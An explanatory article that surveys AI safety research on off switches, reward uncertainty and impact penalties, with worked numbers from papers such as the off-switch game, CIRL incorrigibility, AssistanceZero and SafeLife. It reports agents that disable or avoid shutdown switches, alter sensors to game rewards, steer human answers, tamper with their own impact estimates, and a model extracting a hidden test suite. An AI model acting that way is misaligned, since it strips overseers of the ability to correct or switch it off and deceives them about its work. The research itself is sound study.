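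A perfectly rational human allows the plan exactly when U is positive. The robot can therefore reason that if the human lets it continue, the plan must be good, and if the human switches it off, the plan must be bad and stopping is best. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Its advantage over the better of them is the smaller of two numbers:

P(U > 0) × (average of U when positive) and P(U < 0) × (average loss when U is negative)

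If the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly, both numbers are above zero and it strictly prefers to wait. The equivalence with the average reward does not hold here because the robot learns something about U from the human's decision.

Suppose the cleaning robot could tip out the plant pots, which is worth 30 if the proxy is right and −40 if the second reading is right. The table gives the expected value of acting at once and of waiting, both when the owner always decides correctly and when the owner decides wrongly one time in ten.

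| Belief in the proxy | Act at once | Wait, owner never errs | Wait, owner errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 24 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 26.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 |
| 99% | 29.3 | 29.7 | 26.7 |

With the perfect owner, waiting is always better, but its advantage shrinks from 8 to 0.4 as the robot becomes more confident. With the fallible owner, the robot waits only while its belief in the proxy is below about 92%. Above that, it expects to lose more from the owner's mistakes than it gains from the owner's knowledge. A robot that is completely certain of U will defer only to a human who never errs.

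Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out this trade-off for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is

σ² × (how steeply the chance of approval rises with U) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is what the robot gains because a sensible human is more likely to approve good plans than bad ones. The second is what it would lose if the off switch were pressed at random. The researchers don't think a robot should always defer. They write that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch.

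A designer could make a robot more deferential by making it less certain about its reward than the evidence warrants, but then it chooses worse plans. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more plans to choose from.

Later work generalises the model but keeps its main conditions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too sure of what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational.

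Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, notes a more basic condition, which is that the robot must already be trying to serve the human's preferences, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that. Uncertainty about anything else doesn't have the same effect. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a negative result about agents that maximise a fixed reward but are unsure of the state of the world. In its model, shutting down earns nothing from then on, while tampering with the reward earns more than twice the normal maximum at every later step, so doubt about the state of the world gives the agent no reason to prefer being switched off.

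### When the agent has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the robot's only source of information is whether the human presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what the human wants, and then decide for itself. In the example above, at 80% belief, waiting for the fallible owner is worth 20.8. If the robot could find out exactly what the owner wants before acting, its expected payoff would be 24. It therefore gains by disabling the switch and studying the owner, provided that the study reduces that payoff by less than 3.2.

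The robot defers because people know something it doesn't, which also gives it a reason to learn what they know. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no more reason to defer. It can't resolve any remaining doubt, so it maximises its average reward, like the robot that altered the sensor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference. A capable agent could also foresee that it will stop deferring, and resist being switched off from the start to keep the chance of acting later.

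Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute using the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, so it might well ask people. But their answer could only change the colour of the paperclips, because the AI has no doubt about whether people want paperclips at all.

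Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that an agent which has correctly learned what people want doesn't need to defer. It can overrule a mistaken press of the button, as the self-driving car overrules the toddler. They think the danger is that the agent learns the wrong thing, and that the remedy is a better way of learning. They are right about the danger, but their reply gives up the off switch as protection against errors in learning, which is usually why people want one.

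### When the robot's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small error can be enough to cause failure. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is another name for the assistance game. In the paper's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot calculates the value as 2 + 52θ.

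The faulty robot is still unsure about θ, but it expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human advises. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which results in a loss of 50 and lowers the average outcome by 2.5. No other outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so no strategy gives the human a positive average. Adding an off switch makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey it.

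Carey then considers some repairs. If the programmers force the robot to shut down on command, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the shutdown switch if it can. Another repair is to give a large reward for shutting down, but this makes even the working robot shut down. A third is to give the robot, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the robot's reward and fails if avoiding the switch slightly raises it.

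The cleaning robot has a similar fault without any programming error. Both of its readings give the flush a score of 20, so it is certain that the flush is good. If the owner reaches for the off switch while water pours into the flats below, the robot will conclude that the owner is making a mistake. By the off-switch argument, it then has reason to disable the switch rather than wait.

One response is to give the robot a broader prior, so that no important possibility starts with zero probability. Carey doubts this is practical, because reasoning about every possible world and set of values would take too much computation, and any shortcuts would also need to be free of errors. In an earlier proposal, the robot obeys for a while and checks whether its model predicts what people choose. But a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one may pass this check by predicting that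 the human will take "the action", and then take the bad one itself. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even when the rest of the system is wrong. Carey thinks such a module could probably be built into an assistance game.

Hudson's proposal doesn't use reward uncertainty. The agent can freely refuse updates to its goal, so it has no reason to go out of its way to prevent them. For each action, it receives the value the action would have had if the agent had refused the update, plus a small bonus for accepting. In a small grid, the agent is meant to take the direct route and accept a shutdown request on the way. It accepts even if it is certain of its original goal, so learning more doesn't make it less willing to be corrected.

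### When the agent can steer the answer

So far, what the human wants has been a fact for the agent to discover. In many systems, though, the agent's reward depends on what the human says or does, and the agent can influence that behaviour. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to follow. The child will adopt whatever goal the first parent names, and the reward is 10 for being a banker and 1 for being a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

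Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward it ends up with. They call it *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't alter. Some processes are neither. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays, and the program is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. A reward for White winning and a reward for Black winning remain equally likely, so the process isn't riggable, but the program will reverse the rule because losing is much easier than winning.

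The researchers tested the career example on a four-by-three grid, with money one step away in one direction and a stethoscope one step away in the other. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct, and compared the standard agent with one that pursues the goal the mother would name if asked.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Reward of the other agent |
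|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". If it doesn't ask, its rules still give the banker's reward a weight of one half. Half of 10 is more than the full 1 it could get after asking, so the agent has a reason to stay unsure of its reward.

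The remedy is to define the reward by an event that the agent can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent could still put its own message in the envelope, but that wouldn't change what people would have written. But designers have to specify this imaginary situation precisely and in advance. If people can change the learning process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable.

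Assistance games partly solve this problem by treating the true reward as fixed from the start and everything the human says or does as evidence about it. An agent that coaxes someone into saying "banker" learns nothing about the reward from the answer, and an agent with a correct model of people knows this. The protection therefore depends on the agent having such a model, as the off-switch argument does. It also depends on the agent actually inferring the reward from the evidence. A system trained to get high ratings from people is aiming for the ratings themselves, so it has an incentive to influence them.

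### An assistance game in Minecraft

Researchers had long studied assistance games only in very small worlds, because acting well while unsure of the reward takes a lot of computation. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, made one work on a much larger scale. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both receive +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals.

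Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly places blocks incorrectly, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. After extensive tuning, the best version built only 7% of the house. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

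Their own algorithm separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict the block type at each position in the finished house and the person's next action. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess, then uses these predictions to plan ahead. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's block changes from 200 to 158.

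An assistant's performance depended heavily on the simulated person it trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 sessions and built eight models of human behaviour. Models that simply maximised reward predicted real players badly, and assistants trained with them did worst when paired with the other models. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of real players with some planning. This illustrates Carey's point in practice, since an assistant that learns from people needs a reasonably accurate model of how they behave.

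The researchers compared their assistance-game assistant with two others trained in ways that resemble the training of language models. One predicted what a person building alone would do next, and the other also imitated an expert human assistant. Each built less than 3% of the house, while the assistance-game assistant built 26%. In a study, 16 people rated the helpfulness of the assistance-game assistant at 3.1 out of 5, the one that imitated an expert at 1.7, and an actual expert at 4.0. With the assistance-game assistant's help, they completed their houses with significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, since it would remove other blocks with the same mistake after a player broke one or two wrong ones.

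This is good evidence that an agent can act usefully while unsure of its goal, even when the number of possible goals is vast. It isn't evidence about reward hacking, because the assistant was trained on the true reward and so had no flawed proxy to exploit. The researchers also didn't test whether the assistant would let people switch it off.

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train language models this way. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task, one language model would play the user, and another would judge the result against the description. An assistant would then have reason to ask clarifying questions, and less reason to fool the user, because the judge would have access to what the user had wanted. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the user can't see. But the judge's score and the tests are both proxies, and GPT-5.6 Sol has already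 extracted the contents of a secret test suite. The assistant would be unsure which task the user had in mind, but it would still be trained as if the judge's verdict were the true reward.

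## How is an agent's impact on its environment measured and penalised?

The cleaning robot flooded the flats below because neither of the rewards it considered counted the damage. An impact penalty doesn't need anyone to think of the damage in advance, because it charges for change of any kind:

penalised reward = proxy reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state used for comparison, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number, and the penalty weight λ sets how much that number counts against the reward. Most proposals fit this form, as Lindner and colleagues observe, and differ mainly in their choice of baseline and deviation measure.

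Some tasks require irreversible changes, which is a reason to penalise such changes rather than forbid them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. A ban would stop it from breaking eggs, however large the reward. With a penalty of the right size, the agent breaks the eggs because the reward is large, but walks round a vase because knocking it over would save only a few seconds.

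An enormous reward, if the agent finds one, could outweigh the penalty for any amount of disruption. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, therefore recommend capping the task reward at a level the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty, and leaving the penalty uncapped.

### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts work. Amodei and colleagues had warned that this baseline would make the agent resist changes made by other people. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. Without a penalty, it usually left the sushi alone. When it was penalised for deviating from the starting state, using either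 of the two main deviation measures described below, it took the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten the dish.

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline causes a different problem when a second conveyor belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so the agent is penalised for as long as the real vase is intact.

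Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each of the 15 remaining steps on which the vase is intact. An agent that leaves the vase safely on the floor ends with 35 points. An agent that collects the reward, puts the vase back and lets it break two steps later ends with about 48. Researchers call this kind of undoing *offsetting*. Most of the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline led to offsetting. The clear exceptions penalised only irreversible losses. Lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so it drew no penalty and the agent had nothing to gain by undoing it.

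*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to remove the incentive. This baseline is what would have happened from the state just before the agent's latest action if the agent had done nothing instead. The agent is penalised once, when it lifts the vase. After that, the vase is already on the floor in the baseline too, so leaving it there adds no penalty. In the vase tests, the agent kept the vase safe under every penalty that used this baseline.

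However, comparing only one step at a time misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling in the next step's baseline, so the agent isn't penalised when it breaks. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*. The agent simulates the future twice, once after its action and once after doing nothing, and in both simulations it does nothing from then on. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the agent is penalised when it lets go.

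Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can remove an agent's incentive to undo an action that will cause harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go to a shop. It opens the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then shuts the door behind it. Once the agent is outside, the stepwise baseline already includes the open door and the broken vase, because both will follow if the agent does nothing. Leaving the door open therefore adds no further penalty. The plain inaction baseline still compares the house with one whose door was never opened, which gives the agent a reason to shut the door.

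The three baselines therefore lead to different mistakes:

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt | Door in the wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Keeps the vase safe | Shuts the door |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Puts the vase back | Shuts the door |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe | Leaves the door open |

The task is to save the vase on the belt, so undoing the rescue defeats the purpose. Opening the door is only a way to get to the shop, and the draught it lets in is unwanted. The baselines contain no information about which effects the owner wanted.

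Krakovna and colleagues suggest in their 2020 paper that the task reward could supply this information. A designer would use the plain inaction baseline but reward the agent for every moment the vase is intact, instead of once for lifting it. The agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore other harms that follow from the finished task. Many tasks have no clear moment of completion. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off.

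In the forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), Krakovna, writing as Vika, instead suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward for the task. Lifting the vase off the belt earns a reward, so from then on the baseline includes a safe vase. Opening the door earns nothing, so the agent still has a reason to shut it. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements, so it fails if the designer also gives small rewards for progress along the way. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues still considered offsetting an unsolved problem. They proposed using a diagram of causes and effects to identify which changes follow from reaching the goal, so that the agent would leave those alone and remain free to undo the rest.

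Amodei and colleagues noted that doing nothing can also be drastic. Krakovna and colleagues give an example using a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. A driverless car on a winding road would not be penalised for spilling coffee on its seats, because it would crash anyway if it did nothing.

### Measuring changes in the world

A deviation measure has to ignore most differences, because any action at all rearranges atoms, and the effects spread. Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world with millions or billions of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They call the idea "twenty billion questions". The AI estimates how probable each combination of answers is if it has been running and if nobody ever managed to turn it on. The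 penalty is the largest difference between the two:

penalty = maximum over w of |P(w | turned on) − P(w | never turned on)|

where w is a combination of answers. For the second probability to make sense, the AI must have some chance of staying off. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it.

Comparing probabilities avoids penalising an AI for accidents that nobody could foresee. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, changes their mind, and Alice wins instead of Bob. The consequence is large, but the AI couldn't have predicted it, so its estimate of Alice's chances is about the same whether it is on or off. It would be penalised for a plan to rig the election, because it could predict the result.

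The designer doesn't have to define the facts precisely. The stock exchange figure, for example, could be whatever signal comes down a particular wire. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on having so many facts that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. They also consider defining an AI's impact as low if an ideal reasoner looking at the world perhaps 50 years later would need a great deal of evidence to tell whether the AI had ever run.

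The choice of facts still depends on what people care about. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) recounts Armstrong's argument about an AI whose actions very slightly unbalance the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. Lindner and colleagues give a more practical example, in which the controller of a chemical plant is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It chooses a reaction that makes a small amount of toxic waste over one that makes a larger amount of harmless oxygen. No value of λ corrects this, because the measure ranks the two kinds of waste in the wrong order.

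A strict limit on impact would also rule out large effects that people want, such as deflecting an asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein's solution uses two AIs, each of which calculates one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each AI's objective covers only the case in which the other is off, where the laser would miss and its answer would change almost nothing. Both therefore give the right coordinate, and the laser hits. This fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

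### Measuring lost options

A designer can measure what the agent could still do instead of listing facts. Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of one state from another as γᴺ, where N is the number of steps in the quickest route and γ is a discount factor. If chance affects the route, they use the average value of γᴺ. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in the target state and 0 if it can never get there.

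One option is to penalise the agent according to how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. The trouble is that after any irreversible action, the reachability of the baseline is 0 and the penalty is at its maximum. Breaking a hundred vases then costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* looks at every state instead:

d = average over all states s of max(reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the actual state, 0)

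Suppose a world has three states, which the agent could reach from the baseline in one, two and three steps. With γ = 0.9, their reachabilities are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. An action that puts only the third state out of reach has a deviation of 0.729 / 3, or about 0.24. If the action also puts the second state out of reach, the deviation rises to about 0.51.

In one test, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it to the side, or take a slightly shorter route that pushes it into a corner for good. Both pushes make the starting state unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box even if it later pushes the box back. Penalties based only on whether the baseline state can still be reached failed with all three baselines. Relative reachability succeeded with all three, because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable than a box at the side. But for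 each test, Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight that did best on a hidden score of what the designer wanted, so the results show what each penalty can achieve at its best setting. A designer without such a score would have to find that setting some other way.

### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability treats every state as equally important and requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical in a large world. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner and colleagues introduced, instead uses a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be arbitrary. The agent tracks how much of each reward it could collect if it tried, but doesn't try to collect them.

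If designers give a factory robot the wrong reward, they can correct the reward later, but the correction won't help if the robot has already broken the machines. The robot should therefore stay able to pursue the correct reward, even though nobody has written it yet. Turner and colleagues argue that preserving the robot's ability to pursue many other goals will usually achieve this, because abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Spilled paint, for example, hinders every goal that needs a clean floor.

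Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the Q-value of action a in state s under auxiliary reward i, assuming the agent then does its best for that reward, and ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes:

PENALTY(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + |Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, ∅)| + …

The size of these values is arbitrary, because doubling an auxiliary reward doubles its Q-values without changing what the agent would do to collect it. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the total the agent could attain after doing nothing:

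SCALE(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + Q₂(s, ∅) + …

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the proxy reward. For example, suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and doing nothing leaves the agent able to collect 6 of one and 4 of the other. Pushing a crate into a corner changes these to 3 and 5. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 10, so with λ = 0.67 the push costs 0.67 × 0.4, or about 0.27.

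The agent can learn all this by trial and error. It keeps a table of estimated Q-values for each auxiliary reward and another for the penalised reward. After taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, it updates every table by the same rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (reward + γ × best Q-value in s′ − Q(s, a))

The number α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. The penalised reward depends on the auxiliary tables, so it keeps changing while the agent learns. Turner and colleagues prove that, under the standard conditions for this kind of learning, the auxiliary estimates converge, which makes the penalty converge, and the estimates for the penalised reward then converge too.

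### Why AUP penalises gains as well as losses

Relative reachability penalises only lost options, while AUP penalises any change in what the agent can do, including an increase. Turner and colleagues penalise increases because the designers must remain able to correct the reward, even though a more capable agent could also serve the correct reward better.

Suppose the designers are about to switch the robot off, and it can prevent this by hiding in the factory. A robot that is off can't collect any auxiliary reward, so hiding raises every attainable utility compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding, but a penalty on all changes would be large.

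Krakovna and colleagues tested this with an off switch and a plain inaction baseline. Under both relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only decreases, but not when it also counted increases. The researchers warn, however, that penalising increases can interfere with desirable changes more than penalising decreases does.

Both measures are limited because they count only the agent's own abilities. Naiff and Goel explain that if the agent builds a second agent it doesn't control, or persuades a person to act for it, a penalty on its own gains may miss the extra power. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner gives the example of a vase on the other side of the planet. Breaking the vase would hardly affect what the agent can achieve where it is, so AUP would hardly penalise the agent.

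### The AUP experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids, each designed around one mistake. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal in four of the grids and for rescuing a vase in the other. A hidden score deducted 2 points if the agent made the mistake. By default, there were 30 auxiliary rewards, each giving every state a random number between 0 and 1, and λ was 0.67.

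The main version of AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid and used rollouts to detect delayed effects. A *model-free* version learned only from experience, over 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, and compared actions one step at a time. The researchers averaged its performance over 50 trials, drawing new auxiliary rewards each time.

| Mistake | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP | Model-free AUP |
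|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Made | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Bumping into a person | Made | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Disabling the off switch | Made | Made | Avoided | Made |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Avoided | Made | Avoided | Avoided |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

The last two tests check whether a penalty itself causes bad behaviour. An ordinary agent, with no penalty, passes them because it has no reason to put a vase back or stop a pallet. In the off-switch test, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling the switch, so the best result is to fail the task and let the shutdown happen.

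Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to discourage side effects, even though they had nothing to do with crates or people in particular. If the agent's ability to pursue one reward were unrelated to its ability to pursue another, it would take an enormous number of random rewards to find one that happened to discourage side effects. The result is therefore good evidence that abilities are correlated in these grids, where a few objects affect almost everything the agent can do. It is weaker evidence about large environments such as SafeLife, which later researchers used to test AUP.

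AUP's better score than relative reachability seems to come from its baseline and its penalty on all changes, not from its auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues tested relative reachability in its earlier form, with a plain inaction baseline and a penalty only on losses. It failed only two of the five tests, by putting the vase back and by disabling the off switch. AUP also put the vase back when they gave it the plain inaction baseline, and it also disabled the off switch when they made it penalise only losses. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with AUP's baseline and a penalty on all changes.

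The model-free version disabled the off switch because its penalty compared acting with doing nothing for only one step. For example, if an auxiliary reward gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996 as in the study, an agent that disables the switch now can collect 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250 points. An agent that does nothing now can still collect 249, because the calculation assumes that it will maximise the auxiliary reward from the next step, when it would disable the switch. The difference is 1 point out of 249, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is about 0.003, while reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. A rollout avoids this error by simulating what happens if the agent keeps doing nothing. The agent is then off in one simulated future and on in the other, which produces a large penalty.

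Raising λ didn't solve the problem. The model-free agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those settings it never reached a goal in any of the grids. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can't collect any more auxiliary reward and all the attainable utilities fall to zero. PENALTY then equals SCALE, and the goal is worth 1 − λ, which is 0.33 at the default setting and negative for any λ above 1.

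### When a hack changes very little

These tests all involved changes to the surroundings or to the agent's own future. We can return to the cleaning robot to see how a penalty deals with reward hacking. In the table, each plan's penalised score is its proxy score minus λ times its impact.

| Plan | Proxy score | Impact | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 20 | λ = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
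| Clean | 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 | −10 | −110 |
| Tip out the plant pots and vacuum up the soil | 30 | 8 | 22 | −10 | −130 | −930 |
| Flush the room from the water main | 20 | 12 | 8 | −40 | −220 | −1,420 |
| Alter the sensor | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 40 | −10 |

Suppose first that the robot can only do nothing, clean or tip out the pots. Cleaning scores higher than tipping out the pots when 10 − λ > 30 − 8λ, or λ > 20/7 (about 2.9). It scores higher than doing nothing when λ < 10, so the robot cleans for any λ between these two values. Adding the flush as an option doesn't change this, because it scores lower than tipping out the pots at every λ. The penalty therefore prevents the flood even though nobody told the robot about the flats below.

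Once the robot can alter the sensor, no value of λ makes the robot choose cleaning. Altering the sensor has a higher proxy score than cleaning and a smaller impact, so its score after the penalty is higher by 40 + 0.5λ, which grows with λ. If λ is above 100, the robot stops altering the sensor, but only because it does nothing.

By the same arithmetic, when a hack has a higher proxy score than the intended plan, a λ that favours the intended plan exists only if that plan earns more proxy reward per unit of impact than the hack. Cleaning earns 10 points per unit, tipping out the pots 3.75 and the flush about 1.7, so a suitable λ can make cleaning preferable to either hack. Altering the sensor earns 100 points per unit, so the penalty cannot prevent that hack while still favouring cleaning.

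Hacks by language models often have little more impact on the environment than honest work. In the Countdown-Code task, a model could cheat by changing a number in a text file, which is hardly a bigger change than writing an honest answer. A model that copies a hidden answer may leave its environment in the same state as an honest model would.

The impact of 0.5 is an assumption, and a different measure could give a higher figure. For example, if some of AUP's auxiliary rewards depended on the sensor's reading, altering the sensor could greatly change how much of those rewards the robot could collect, making the penalty large. But a designer who chose auxiliary rewards for this purpose would already have thought of the hack and could seal the sensor instead.

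A capable agent might also tamper with the measurement of its impact. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent calculates its impact from its own model of the world, so it can lower the penalty by changing the model instead of its behaviour. They think the incentive to do this would be stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because an agent that believes its actions have little impact can pursue its other goals in the real world without being penalised for the damage.

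## Do impact penalties work outside small test worlds?

Researchers first tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in grids with only dozens of states, and each grid had one mistake to avoid. Larger worlds have many possible mistakes, and too many states for an agent to keep a table of Q-values for all of them. AUP has had some success in one larger world, a game called SafeLife, although the benefit varied a lot between tasks.

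### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a game based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid where every cell is alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. Even simple patterns can develop in ways that are hard to predict. SafeLife adds an agent that walks around and creates or destroys live cells next to it. The agent earns three points for each live cell it creates in a blue goal area, one for each red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit.

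The levels also contain green patterns, which don't affect the reward. Many are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them while working nearby. They represent everything a designer forgot to mention, so Wainwright and Eckersley say it would be cheating to train an agent with a penalty specific to green cells.

The side-effect score measures the difference between where the green cells end up and where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. It is roughly the amount of green that would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other, multiplied by the distance it would have to move. An agent that disturbs nothing scores zero, and each disturbed pattern typically adds about 4.

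### An auxiliary reward from random exploration

In the small grids, AUP's auxiliary rewards gave every state a random number. SafeLife has billions of states, and an agent would need far too much experience to learn Q-values for a random number attached to each. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, therefore generated an auxiliary reward that was still arbitrary but easier to learn:

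1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
2. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, learns to reduce each recorded view to a single number. This number becomes the auxiliary reward.
3. The agent spends a million steps learning to collect the auxiliary reward, which produces a second network that estimates its Q-values.
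4. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trains on the game's reward minus an AUP penalty. The penalty is λ times the difference between the auxiliary Q-value of its action and that of doing nothing.

During the last stage, λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1, so the agent learns the task before the penalty becomes large. No one ever tells the agent that green cells matter.

### How well it worked

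Turner and colleagues compared AUP with PPO trained on the game's reward alone. They also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. Each agent trained on eight random levels and was scored on those levels.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects compared with PPO | Simple penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | Higher | 28% | Less reward, also few side effects |
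| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% | Less reward, far fewer side effects |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% | Less reward, fewer side effects |
| Build patterns near cells that spawn at random | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

The last task is the best evidence for AUP. New yellow cells keep appearing there whatever the agent does, so the simple penalty, which applies to any difference from the starting state, punishes the agent for changes it didn't cause. The agent with this penalty wandered erratically. In the other three tasks, the levels don't change by themselves, so the simple penalty comes close to measuring the damage to green cells, which is what the researchers scored.

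AUP's higher reward on two tasks was surprising because Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must make an agent worse at its task. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided the agent's learning, but they didn't test this. AUP did have a drawback among the extra green cells, where its episodes averaged about 780 steps, compared with 472 for PPO.

The researchers tuned their settings only on the easy building task, which makes the results on the other three more convincing. But the size of the benefit depends on which random levels the agent gets. In a separate set of runs on the easy task, AUP caused just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28%. Side effects also tended to increase with the number of training levels, although even AUP's worst setting beat PPO at every number tried, and also when each episode used a new level.

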